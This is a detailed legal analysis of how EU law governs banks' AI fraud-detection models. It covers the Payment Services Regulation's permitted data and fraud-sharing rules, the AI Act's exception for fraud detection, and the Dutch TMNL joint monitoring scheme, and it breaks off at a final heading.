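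The article might affect a bank's fraud model mainly by letting people withdraw their data from training. The Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. Under the current rules, a bank can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, and stopping fraud may well qualify. If the unconditional right survives and covers fraud detection, the holder of a mule account could insist that the bank remove the account's records from the training data.

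Another proposal in the April text could help banks more. It would allow AI developers to process special-category data where this is "incidental and residual", meaning they did not set out to use such data but some remained anyway. A payment to a clinic among millions of other payments might qualify. A bank that deliberately trains its model on payment descriptions would find it harder to argue that its use of such data was incidental, because it knows what customers write in them.

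## The EU Payment Services Regulation: a fixed list of permitted data

Under the GDPR, each bank must decide for itself which customer data its fraud-detection model may use. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would settle part of this question by listing the kinds of data banks may use to monitor payments for fraud. It would also require banks to carry out this monitoring and to warn each other about suspected fraudsters. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026, contains the wording agreed between the Council and the European Parliament. The regulation had not become law by early November 2026. Its rules would apply to all payment service providers, not only banks.

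The new rules respond to the changing nature of fraud more than to its amount. Arnal (2026), in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence under the Payment Services Regulation*, an analysis for the European Credit Research Institute, notes that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2023 and 2024. The regulation mainly addresses authorised push payment fraud, which checking the payer's identity cannot detect.

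### What banks must check, and with which data

Article 83 requires both banks involved in a payment to monitor it. The payer's bank must do so before it executes the payment, which for an instant transfer means in real time, and the payee's bank before it makes the money available. Besides preventing fraud, monitoring helps a bank decide when it can skip strong customer authentication, the login or payment check that combines, for example, a password with the customer's phone.

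EU technical standards have required monitoring since September 2019, as Berryman (2026), a payments practitioner, points out in the essay *The monitoring you have to prove*. The new rule is that each bank may process only the data the article lists, and only as far as necessary for monitoring.

| Kind of data | Payer's bank | Payee's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Information on the payer, including how they typically behave when they log in or confirm payments | The payer's name |
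| Payee | Information on the payee, including the account number or other unique identifier | Information on the payee |
| Account | The payer's account, including its transaction history | The payee's account, including its transaction history |
| Payment | Amount, payment instrument, currency, date, time and payee's identifier | Amount, payment instrument, currency, date and time |
| Session | Session data, including the range of internet addresses used | Not on the list |
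| Device | Device data, including device identifiers | Not on the list |
| Other banks' warnings | Information received through sharing arrangements | Information received through sharing arrangements |

The list fixes the categories but leaves some room for interpretation, because several entries consist of a general term followed by "including". "Information on the payer" could cover most of the profile data that improved Revolut's model. The free-text description of a payment is presumably "transaction information", although the article does not mention it. Even if a data field fits a category, the bank must still show that it needs the data. This would apply to the apps installed on a customer's phone, which may count as device data. The list more clearly excludes data about people who are neither payer nor payee, such as a customer's phone contacts.

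The shorter list for the payee's bank creates a problem in detecting mule accounts. One phone controlling ten accounts in ten different names is a strong sign of a mule network, but the payee's bank is apparently not allowed to use the phone's identifier to check an incoming payment. Device data is a separate item on the list for the payer's bank, which suggests that legislators deliberately left it off the shorter list, although the payee's bank could argue that the identifier is "information on the payee". The restriction may do less harm than it seems to, because when the mule passes the money on, the same bank becomes the payer's bank and can use the data on the longer list to stop the outgoing payment.

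### Payments that reveal sensitive facts

Under the GDPR's public-interest exception, banks may process special-category data, such as payments to a union or a clinic, only if a specific law provides for it. Article 80 of the new regulation would be such a law. It allows banks to process this data where necessary to provide payment services or to comply with the regulation, whose duties include fraud monitoring.

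In return, banks must set technical limits on reusing the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation or encryption. They must also train staff, restrict access and record who looked at the data. The Regulation would remove the main legal doubt about using whole payment histories in fraud detection. It would not entitle a bank to use a customer's religion as a feature, because the bank would have to prove that the model needs it. Masking the names of churches and clinics would still be sensible where it does not weaken detection.

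### Five years, counted from different dates

A bank may keep monitoring data only as long as it needs them, and no longer than five years after the customer relationship ends. According to the recitals, legislators copied this period from anti-money-laundering law so that banks would have one rule for both.

The five-year limit does little to protect long-standing customers. If someone opens an account at 20 and closes it at 60, the bank could keep records of their first year's payments until they are 65. The requirement that the data still be necessary protects them more.

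A stricter limit applies to data that a bank receives from other banks under Article 83a. The bank must delete this data no later than five years after the suspected fraudulent transaction, even if the person is still a customer. Recital 102a conflicts with this by applying the longer period to shared data too. A recital cannot override an article, so banks should plan for the shorter period.

### Refunds when a bank cannot prove that it checked

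If a bank fails to monitor a payment and the payer loses money, the bank is liable. Article 83 also puts the burden of proof on the banks. The payer's bank must refund the payment unless it gives the payer evidence that both it and the payee's bank monitored the payment. It does not have to refund a payer who acted fraudulently.

Berryman notes that this right to a refund does not depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. Under current law, a bank usually answers a complaint by showing that the customer passed the authentication check. That evidence would not help here, because a customer can pass the check while a fraudster coaches them on the phone. A general description of the bank's monitoring system would not be enough either, because it would not show what happened with the disputed payment.

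If the payee's bank did not monitor the payment, it must reimburse the payer's bank for the refund. The text does not explain how the payer's bank should get evidence from the payee's bank. A time-stamped confirmation sent with the payment data would be a simple solution and reveal little about the payee.

The article and its recital also differ on which payments qualify. The recital refers to refunds for payments that resulted from fraud, while the refund sentence in the article has no such condition. Suppose the bank in the earlier worked example has lost its monitoring records for 1% of its million payments. The article, if read literally, would let customers reclaim all 10,000 of those payments, nearly all of them legitimate. Under the recital, the bank would owe refunds only for the undetected frauds among them, or about one payment. Courts will probably prefer the recital's version,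 because the literal one would refund honest payers for goods they received.

A bank can therefore be at fault for using too little data as well as too much. Article 83 sets a minimum: monitoring must take into account stolen login details, the amount of each payment, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware in the login session and unusual use of any device or software the bank supplied. A bank that stopped looking for malware to protect its customers' privacy could not prove that it had done the required monitoring. But a bank does not have to prove that its monitoring worked, so the victims of the 100 frauds that the model missed would get no refund under this article if the bank kept proper records. Some could claim under Article 59, which covers consumers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank.

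To defend itself, the bank needs a record of every payment, including those that raised no suspicion. It can keep the record small by noting only the time, the categories of data checked and the result.

### Refusing a payment

Under the recitals, an unusual payment is a reason to look more closely, but it is not by itself an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. This seriously constrains a model that mainly measures how far a payment departs from a customer's habits. To suspect fraud in the €900 transfer to a new payee, the bank would need further evidence, such as a warning from another bank about the recipient's account. The recitals also bar a bank from refusing a transfer only because the recipient's name does not match the account number.

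For slower payments, the bank should contact the payer before deciding and explain the risk it sees. This duty does not apply to instant transfers, which leave the bank only ten seconds. If the bank refuses either kind of payment, it must tell the payer, give the reason and explain how to have the decision corrected. It can't charge a fee for a refusal based on suspected fraud.

Recital 86f permits a fully automated refusal if the bank takes suitable measures to protect the customer's rights. This supports a bank that relies on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions authorised by EU law, but the authorisation would still have to come from the articles of the Payment Services Regulation.

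### Sharing suspicions between banks

Article 83a requires banks to join arrangements for sharing information on fraud. A bank must share data when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect one of its own or another bank's customers and sharing is necessary to prevent or detect fraud. The article gives banks no basis for pooling all their customers' payment data to search for patterns, as Dutch banks tried to do.

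The requirement for justified reasons matters because about 93% of the alerts in the worked example were false. If the bank shared every alert, other banks would add these errors to their own scores. A sensible bank will therefore have an analyst confirm a suspicion before sharing it.

Banks may share the reasons for their suspicion and the data they can use for their own monitoring, but not the payer's behavioural profile, which describes how that person typically acts when logging in or confirming a payment. Arnal sees this exclusion as a sign that the regulation permits fraud intelligence but not the free circulation of behavioural profiles. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because banks can learn little about the criminal who received the money from the way a victim types.

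The regulation is less clear about payment histories. The article includes them in the data that banks may share, but the recitals limit sharing to the specific payment under suspicion and exclude connected payments before or after it. A bank that follows the recitals will sometimes withhold useful evidence, because a mule account often becomes recognisable only from a series of quick transfers. The bank can still describe that pattern in its reasons without sending the individual payments.

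Before they start, the participating banks must carry out a joint data protection impact assessment and, if serious risks would remain, consult the data protection authority. Banks that join later do not need a new assessment. The arrangement must also set out who is responsible for what under data protection law, which will matter when a wrongly reported person needs to know where to complain.

A bank may not close an account or reject a new customer solely because of information from another bank that it has not assessed itself. The recitals are stricter and call for a detailed investigation before a bank withdraws its services. How much this protects customers depends on how well the bank assesses the information. If a bank closed nearly every account that other banks reported, its assessment would be a formality, much like the lender's decisions in the SCHUFA case. The rule also seems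 not to cover individual payments, so a person's transfers could fail because of a warning long before anyone considers closing the account.

### A suspected mule account

Suppose a customer of bank A pays €900 to an account at bank B for a used camera advertised online. The camera does not arrive, the advertisement disappears and the seller stops answering. The customer complains to bank A, where an analyst notices that the account at bank B is not in the seller's name. Together, these facts probably amount to an objectively justified suspicion.

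Bank A sends a warning that includes the account number, the holder's name, the amount, date and time of the payment, and the reasons for the warning. It leaves out how its own customer usually logs in, because the regulation forbids sharing that. It should also leave out the customer's device data, which are on the permitted list but unnecessary here because they contain no information about the seller.

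Bank B can use the warning when it scores payments to and from the account. It then examines its own records. They might show that the account is three weeks old, has received six payments from strangers and has passed each one on within minutes. With this evidence of its own, Bank B can hold back the next incoming payment and return it to the sender's bank. It must do so if the evidence is strong, consistent and undisputed, and no other explanation is plausible.

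Bank B must also report its suspicion under anti-money-laundering law, because fraud produces illegal proceeds. It can close the account, since it has made its own assessment.

But bank B might find an eight-year-old account with a monthly salary and no unusual transfers. When it calls the holder, it learns that the seller is the holder's partner, who went into hospital before sending the camera and has since refunded the buyer. Bank B could not then lawfully close the account based on the warning alone. Article 83a does not separately require bank A to withdraw a mistaken warning. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring bank A to correct inaccurate data and, normally, to inform those who received it.

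If the payment took place on 1 March 2029, bank B would have to delete the warning by 1 March 2034. In the innocent case, it would have little reason to keep the warning for long.

### Platforms and phone companies

The camera fraud began with an advertisement, which neither bank could see. Article 59a requires a bank that traces a fraud to online content to notify the company hosting it. It also requires telephone and messaging providers, very large online platforms and very large search engines to set up channels for communicating with banks. These companies may exchange personal data with banks where they have justified grounds for suspicion, but the regulation does not oblige them to hand over everything relevant.

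Arnal identifies a circular problem in this arrangement. A platform may not know that an advertisement leads to fraudulent payments until a bank reports it, and the bank may not recognise the payments as fraud without information from the platform. Because the exchange depends on existing suspicion, it does little to help either of them detect fraud that neither yet suspects. The argument is persuasive, but under the alternative, platforms would share data about many people whom nobody suspects. The recitals also warn providers against general and indiscriminate monitoring of communications.

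Platforms have a financial reason to act on a bank's notices. A hosting company that knows about illegal content and fails to remove it may have to compensate the bank for refunds to victims. A bank that carefully documents its notices therefore protects its own claim to compensation as well as future customers.

### Whether the list covers training a model

Articles 83 and 83a do not mention training a fraud-detection model, and neither do the recitals on data protection and monitoring. The closest passage is recital 103, which says banks should constantly improve their monitoring and make full use of technology such as artificial intelligence.

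There is a good argument that training falls under the article anyway. Banks must have monitoring systems that can detect fraud, and Article 83 requires them to base these systems on an analysis of previous payments. A bank can't build a learning system without training it on such payments. Recital 105 also allows banks to use shared data for "enhancing transaction monitoring", which fits training too.

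The counter-argument is that the duty to monitor concerns individual payments, while training uses the records of millions of customers whose payments may never raise an alert. Banks can also monitor payments with fixed rules written by fraud staff, so a regulator could ask whether a bank needs a model trained on everyone's data. Legislators mentioned artificial intelligence but not training, so a cautious bank would keep legitimate interest as a second legal basis.

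Even on the broader reading, the list covers training for only the purposes in Article 83. A bank with a multi-purpose model like Revolut's would need either a separate legal basis for the model's other uses or a separate model.

Other banks' warnings are suspicions, and a bank that labels them as confirmed frauds when training its model will teach it to repeat the other banks' mistakes. The bank must also delete these warnings earlier than its own records, so it has to mark them in the training set to remove them on time.

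### What the data-protection authorities asked for

In May 2024, while the legislation was still under negotiation, the EDPB asked in its Statement 2/2024 for further safeguards so that transaction monitoring would interfere with people's data only as far as necessary and proportionate to prevent fraud. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, had already commented on the Commission's proposal in Opinion 39/2023.

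By that standard, the April text does well on sharing, because banks need a justified suspicion, must leave out behavioural profiles and must assess the risks together beforehand. It does less well on a bank's own monitoring, because broad entries such as "information on the payer" let each bank decide what is necessary, and the retention limit can allow decades of storage. Customers also have to rely on the general GDPR rules to get a mistaken warning withdrawn. The authorities can still press these points, because they will continue to supervise how banks process personal data under the regulation.

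### Certainty now, rigidity later

Arnal supports the regulation overall but warns that it gains legal certainty by giving up flexibility. Article 83a limits sharing to categories fixed by law, and the text contains no quick procedure for adding new ones. If criminals change their methods, a signal that becomes important may not fit any category. Banks would then have to wait for regulators to clarify the rules or for legislators to amend them.

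In one of Berryman's examples, a customer is on the phone while confirming a payment and may be following a fraudster's instructions. The customer's own bank can probably use this signal as data on the payer's behaviour, if it can lawfully detect the call. It is doubtful that the bank could tell another bank about the call. The ban on sharing profiles may not apply, because a call during one suspicious payment is not typical behaviour, but the bank can only recognise the call as unusual by comparing it with such a profile.

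The fixed list is less of a problem for a bank's own monitoring, since its broad categories leave room for new signals. The EBA also has to draft technical standards for monitoring and review them regularly. It can use these to explain how existing categories apply to new kinds of fraud, but not to add categories.

There is also a strong case for a fixed list. Customers can find out in advance what a bank may examine, and a regulator can check a model's features against the categories one by one. Banks also no longer have to justify using account histories or device identifiers from scratch. A list that banks could extend themselves would lose these advantages, and fraud departments would nearly always find a reason to extend it. Asking legislators for a new category is slow, but it requires someone to explain publicly why banks need more data.

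Arnal's other concern, which may prove more urgent, is that the regulation does not create a common European system for sharing, while national, private and industry schemes are already emerging. If these schemes use different formats and thresholds for suspicion, a bank may have to report the same account several times, and an account flagged in one scheme may go unnoticed in another. Arnal proposes common technical requirements and a network, led by the European Payments Council, that would connect the schemes without a central database. This is better for privacy than a single database, but a mistaken warning would also spread further, so the network would need a reliable way to send corrections.

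### When the rules will apply

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Council of the EU and European Parliament reach provisional agreement*, 2025). Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

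The Council adopted its formal position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. On 2 November, Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament's second reading was still to come. The chair of the economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's position without amendments, so major changes are unlikely. After Parliament votes, the regulation still needs to be signed and published.

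The article numbers here are from the April text. EU lawyers usually renumber inserted articles such as 59a and 83a before publication, so banks should check the final version before citing them in contracts or impact assessments.

According to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the rules will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the EU published the regulation in January 2027, the rules would start to apply between July and October 2028. The EBA has a year from the regulation's entry into force to submit its draft standards on monitoring. Banks could therefore have only about half a year between seeing the technical details and having to prove that they comply for each payment.

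## The EU AI Act: why fraud detection is mostly not "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could cause. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses under strict requirements. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face few rules under the Act. Although a bank's fraud-detection model can stop a customer from paying rent, it usually belongs in this last group.

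### Credit scoring and the exception for fraud

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. One is access to essential services, where point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except for systems used to detect financial fraud.

Recital 58, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its online guide to the Act, explains that credit scores determine whether people can get money, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination by ethnic origin, gender, disability or age. It adds that AI systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but gives no reason for this exception. The wording suggests that legislators did not want to burden systems that other EU laws already require or expect. Payment monitoring fits that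 description, and the Payment Services Regulation will strengthen the duty to carry it out.

The exception mainly matters for tools that banks use during a loan application, such as software that detects forged payslips. Most fraud models would fall outside point 5(b) even without it, because they estimate whether a payment is fraudulent, not whether a customer will repay a loan.

### Duties that a bank avoids

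If a fraud model were high-risk, the bank or its supplier would have the duties in the first two columns below. The third column shows the closest rule that applies when those duties do not.

| Duty | What it requires | Nearest rule for an excepted fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Use relevant and representative training data, and examine them for bias | GDPR rules on accuracy and fairness |
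| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically | Proof of monitoring under the Payment Services Regulation, once it applies |
| Human oversight | Let trained people understand, override and stop the system | GDPR right to human intervention in certain solely automated decisions |
| Registration | Enter the system in an EU database | None |
| Right to an explanation | Explain the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone | GDPR right to an explanation of solely automated decisions |
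| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Assess the effects on people before first use and notify the authority | Data protection impact assessment, which the bank usually keeps to itself |

The biggest loss for customers is the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. This right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, provided that the decision is based on a high-risk system's output. If the fraud detection system counted as high-risk, a customer whose account an analyst closes after an alert would therefore have a right to an explanation that the GDPR does not give them.

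None of these duties applies yet, even to credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the GDPR reform still under negotiation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives a lack of technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

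The Commission is still preparing the template for the fundamental rights assessment. It will accept comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the high-risk duties will apply to a private company's system that was in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly. Routine retraining on new fraud labels probably does not count as such a change, but adding a lending function might.

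### The Commission's draft guidelines

The main guidance on where the exception ends is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so, and the answers below are based on the draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

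Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A bank that builds its own model is the provider. It cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding human review. To use the fraud exception, it must show that fraud detection is the system's main intended use.

Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, but this exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). A fraud model that evaluates customers' behaviour profiles them. If such a model is used for credit scoring and fails the fraud exception, the bank cannot rely on Article 6(3) instead.

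### A model that only scores payments

The model that scores the €900 transfer is not high-risk under point 5(b), because a fraud score does not measure the customer's ability or willingness to repay.

Using the model to find mule accounts as part of anti-money-laundering checks also falls outside point 5(b), but for a different reason. Under the draft guidelines, the fraud exception does not cover these checks. They are excluded only because they do not normally assess creditworthiness. If a bank linked its money-laundering score to its lending decisions, the model could fall within point 5(b).

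### A fraud score that also feeds a loan decision

Suppose a customer applies for a €10,000 loan. The bank's fraud tool examines the payslips and returns a score from 0 to 100, and the bank sends every application above 80 to an investigator. The tool falls under the exception for fraud detection. The European Commission accepts that such a system stays outside point 5(b) even if its output may be used to assess creditworthiness. The model that estimates whether the customer will repay is still high-risk.

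If the bank also subtracts the fraud score from each applicant's credit score, it could refuse a loan to someone with a fraud score of 30, which is far below the level at which it would investigate. The bank would be treating a weak sign of fraud as evidence about repayment, which is hard to describe as fraud detection.

In the draft guidelines, the exception for fraud detection covers a tool whose output reaches a credit decision, but another rule treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Taken literally, the second rule could cancel the first, since a fraud score that reaches a loan officer will usually influence the decision. A workable reading is that the exception applies while the bank uses the tool to check whether an application is genuine, and that the tool becomes part of the credit-scoring system once the bank uses its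 output to judge whether the applicant will repay. The final guidelines should settle this.

A bank that buys a tool sold only for fraud detection and then uses it to score borrowers has changed the tool's intended purpose. The bank can then take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user.

Models that serve several purposes are even harder to classify. Revolut's model supports both fraud detection and credit scoring. In a passage on banks' capital models, the Commission writes that a system's main purpose is irrelevant if one of its purposes is credit scoring. That is hard to reconcile with the "main intended use" test for fraud. A bank with such a model could argue that it runs two systems built on the same model. The draft requires the bank, as provider, and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act to identify case by case where one system ends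 and another begins, for instance from the software, objectives and outputs. It is safer to assume that the lending function is high-risk. The draft limits the compliance check to that function, so the bank would not have to make its fraud detection meet the same standard.

### An insurer's combined pricing and fraud tool

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, with no exception for fraud. If an insurer's tool sets a premium and also flags applicants who may have lied about smoking, the whole tool is high-risk. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* gives the same reading of the draft guidelines and notes that the fraud function can avoid this classification only if the insurer shows that it is a separate system with its own purpose.

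Under the draft, point 5(c) does not cover software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, because the insurer has already set the price and accepted the customer. Point 5(c) does not cover car or home insurance at all.

This affects banks as well as insurers, because many banks sell life cover that repays a mortgage if the borrower dies, and the Commission counts such cover as life insurance. A tool that checks a customer's application for fraud could fall under the fraud exception when the bank uses it for the mortgage, but be high-risk when it helps set the price of the cover. The difference comes from the wording of two neighbouring points, and recital 58 does not explain it.

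### Bans that still apply

A fraud model excepted from the high-risk category must still comply with the Act's prohibitions. The most relevant one bans using AI to predict the risk that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

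Scoring the €900 payment should fall outside the ban, because the model estimates whether this payment is fraudulent, and the customer is more likely to be the victim than the offender. Under Recital 42, the ban also does not cover analytics that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of fraud by companies.

Detecting mule accounts comes closer to what the ban covers. If a bank uses only age, nationality, occupation and neighbourhood to score how likely new customers are to lend their accounts to criminals, the ban probably applies, because these customers have done nothing suspicious. If an account has received six payments from strangers and passed each one on within minutes, the bank has facts that a model may help an analyst assess. A system that closes the account without an analyst gets less protection from this wording, because it does not support a human assessment.

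The ban on social scoring limits how a bank can use its fraud-detection results. A bank could breach the ban by selling its fraud scores to landlords as a general measure of trustworthiness, because this would disadvantage tenants in a context unrelated to the one in which the bank collected the data.

### Typing rhythm, voices and emotions

The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so it covers typing rhythm. Comparing a customer's typing with their own stored pattern is biometric verification, which Annex III does not treat as high-risk when its only purpose is to confirm the person's identity. But if a bank secretly checked every login against a database of known fraudsters' typing patterns, it might be using remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists as high-risk.

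Emotion recognition is also on that list, and the definition includes inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. In authorised push payment fraud, a frightened customer may be following a criminal's instructions over the phone. A tool that detects fear in the customer's voice could be high-risk even if the bank uses it only to protect that customer. The fraud exception in point 5(b) would not apply, because it does not extend to biometrics. A bank can avoid the problem by using non-biometric signs, such as a phone call in progress during the payment.

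### AI literacy and the GDPR

Banks must also take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI softened this duty, which no longer requires a "sufficient level" of knowledge. A useful minimum for a fraud analyst would be to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was about 93% in the earlier worked example.

The GDPR applies in full, including its limits on solely automated decisions. Under the AI Act's new Article 4a, a bank may exceptionally use special-category data to look for bias in a system that is not high-risk. It could, for instance, test whether the 5,000 wrongly flagged payments in the worked example come disproportionately from one ethnic group. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them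 once it has corrected the bias.

A bank may use this permission to test whether its fraud model discriminates, but it does not have to. The provider of a high-risk credit model, by contrast, must examine its training data for bias. Many banks also lack reliable ethnicity records, so a bank that wanted to run the test would first have to ask customers for their ethnicity or estimate it.

### The EBA's comparison with banking law

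Supporters of the exception can point to the many rules banks already follow. In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU rules on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payment services. It found no significant contradictions, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025). Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives examples of how the two sets of rules complement each other. The Act requires users of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep logs and report incidents, and banks already have to manage risks, keep records and report major computer failures.

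Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions that the two frameworks may not fit together smoothly even though they don't contradict each other, and that a bank complying with one does not automatically comply with the other. The comparison also covers little about fraud models, because the EBA concentrated on credit scoring. A record kept for a banking supervisor does not explain to a customer why their account was closed, even if it shows that the bank managed its own risks.

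### The case for the exception and the objection to it

The best argument for the exception is that criminals change their methods, and a bank may need to alter its model within days to keep up. High-risk status would add documentation and, after a substantial modification, a new assessment of whether the system complies. During the delay, customers would lose money to a fraud that the bank already knew how to detect. Another argument is that banks must follow other rules anyway. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 158* notes that financial services law already has governance and risk-management requirements that apply when banks use AI.

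One objection to this exemption is that a wrongly blocked account can harm a person as much as a refused loan. Someone who is refused a loan can still receive a salary and pay the rent, but someone whose only account is frozen may be unable to do either. The Commission's draft strengthens this objection by listing bank accounts and payment services among essential private services. An AI system that a bank uses to refuse someone an account is high-risk if the refusal is based on a poor credit score, but not if it is based on a fraud score.

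Fraud detection can also cause the discrimination that recital 58 describes as a risk of credit scoring, since a model may learn to treat payments common in one immigrant community as suspicious. Existing law only partly addresses this because of the gaps in explanation and bias testing described above.

The objection is much stronger for account closures, where a bank has time to meet extra duties, than for payment holds, where a slower response could do more harm than good. The present exception treats both the same because it depends on the system's purpose, not on the consequences for the customer.

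The EU could correct this without rewriting the Act. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add a use if its risks are comparable to those of uses already listed. It does this by delegated act, which is faster than ordinary legislation. It could add AI systems used to refuse or close payment accounts and leave the scoring of individual payments outside the high-risk rules.

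## Pooling data between banks: the Dutch joint monitoring company and federated learning

Stolen money often passes through several banks. Suppose a customer of bank A sends €900 to a mule account at bank B, and the mule immediately sends half of it to an account at bank C and half to one at bank D. Each bank sees only the payments into and out of its own accounts. An analyst with the records of all four could trace the money and notice that the accounts at C and D also receive money from twenty other mules.

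Five Dutch banks tried to pool their data by copying records into one place, but gave up after four years. Researchers propose federated learning as an alternative, in which several institutions train one model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its records on its own systems.

### Transactie Monitoring Nederland

In September 2019 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank announced a six-month study of whether a joint organisation to monitor payments was technically feasible and what legal problems it might cause (ABN AMRO, *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering*, 2019). In July 2020 they founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to detect money laundering, not payment fraud.

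In a pilot, the five banks combined one batch of data covering a year of transactions, according to *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, an article from ACAMS, a professional association for financial-crime specialists. They planned to share data more often later and to build one transaction-screening model instead of five. Compliance officers would also be able to exchange the names of companies they suspected of belonging to a larger scheme.

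TMNL collected the data centrally in pseudonymised form. Linking payments across banks requires each company to have the same code in every bank's records, so the codes hide names from analysts but leave the connections between accounts visible. In March 2024 TMNL was still monitoring only business customers, as PONT Data & Privacy reported in *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024).

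In *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, TMNL's chief executive, Siegers, describes its work as finding potentially unusual patterns that no single bank can see. The Dutch financial intelligence unit has described a scheme that fits this account, in which firms in parcel delivery, construction and health care pay some of their staff with criminals' cash. The firm and the supplier of the cash may use different banks, and each bank may see only what looks like an ordinary business payment. The value of pooling depends on how many cases the five banks would have missed on their own and how many innocent businesses the joint analysis flagged, but neither description gives these numbers.

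### Why the data protection authority objected

Dutch law did not let banks outsource transaction monitoring, and banks needed a clearer legal basis for sharing transactions. The government therefore drafted a bill that would have gone much further than TMNL's work with business customers. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government in its *Advies consultatieversie voorstel voor de wet plan van aanpak witwassen* (2020) to drop the bill unless the government could meet its objections. As safeguards, the government then limited joint monitoring to the five largest banks, left out private individuals' payments below €100 and required pseudonymisation.

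The authority still called the plan a "banking dragnet" in October 2022, as IAPP reported in *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). It gave its reasons most fully in a letter to the finance minister, *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023). Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that restricts data protection must be suitable for its aim, proportionate, and the least intrusive measure available.

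The five banks had 90% of the market, and the bill covered about 10 billion transactions a year. Banks were sending the financial intelligence unit about 68,000 reports a year, of which it treated 15,000 as suspicious. If each suspicious report concerned one payment, about 1.5 payments per million would be suspicious. A joint model as accurate as the one in the earlier worked example would then produce about 4,000 false positives for each suspicious payment it found. The real share of laundering must be higher, because banks miss a lot of it, and the purpose of pooling data was to find what they miss. The authority also complained that there was too little sound research on the scale of the problem or on how well the existing system worked.

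The minister had pointed to pseudonymisation as a safeguard. The authority replied that replacing names with codes greatly reduces the danger if data leak but does not protect people from the consequences of the analysis. A business whose code triggers an alert is investigated by name once the alert reaches its bank.

The bill also made joining the scheme optional for banks, so the authority concluded that the processing could not be strictly necessary and that banks could not rely on a legal obligation for it. This is probably its best legal argument, because it does not depend on weighing privacy against crime. Its argument that a national scheme may be unsuitable for an international problem is weaker. Such a scheme would lose track of money that leaves the country, but it could still detect Dutch firms paying Dutch workers with criminal cash.

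In its written contribution to a parliamentary hearing in January 2023, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens focused on the effects on customers. Someone classified as high-risk, rightly or wrongly, might be unable to get an account at any bank and would have to go to court to fix it. Payment histories also reveal religion and ethnicity, so a system that treats deviation from the norm as suspicious can discriminate. A later government might also use the database for other purposes.

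The authority suggested in 2020 that a less intrusive tool might already exist. Dutch financial institutions keep incident registers of conduct that has harmed or could harm them, and under strict conditions they can enter a person's name and date of birth in a linked register that other members can check. This works for known suspects, including known fraudsters, but can't reveal a network that nobody has noticed.

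### How EU law ended the Dutch model

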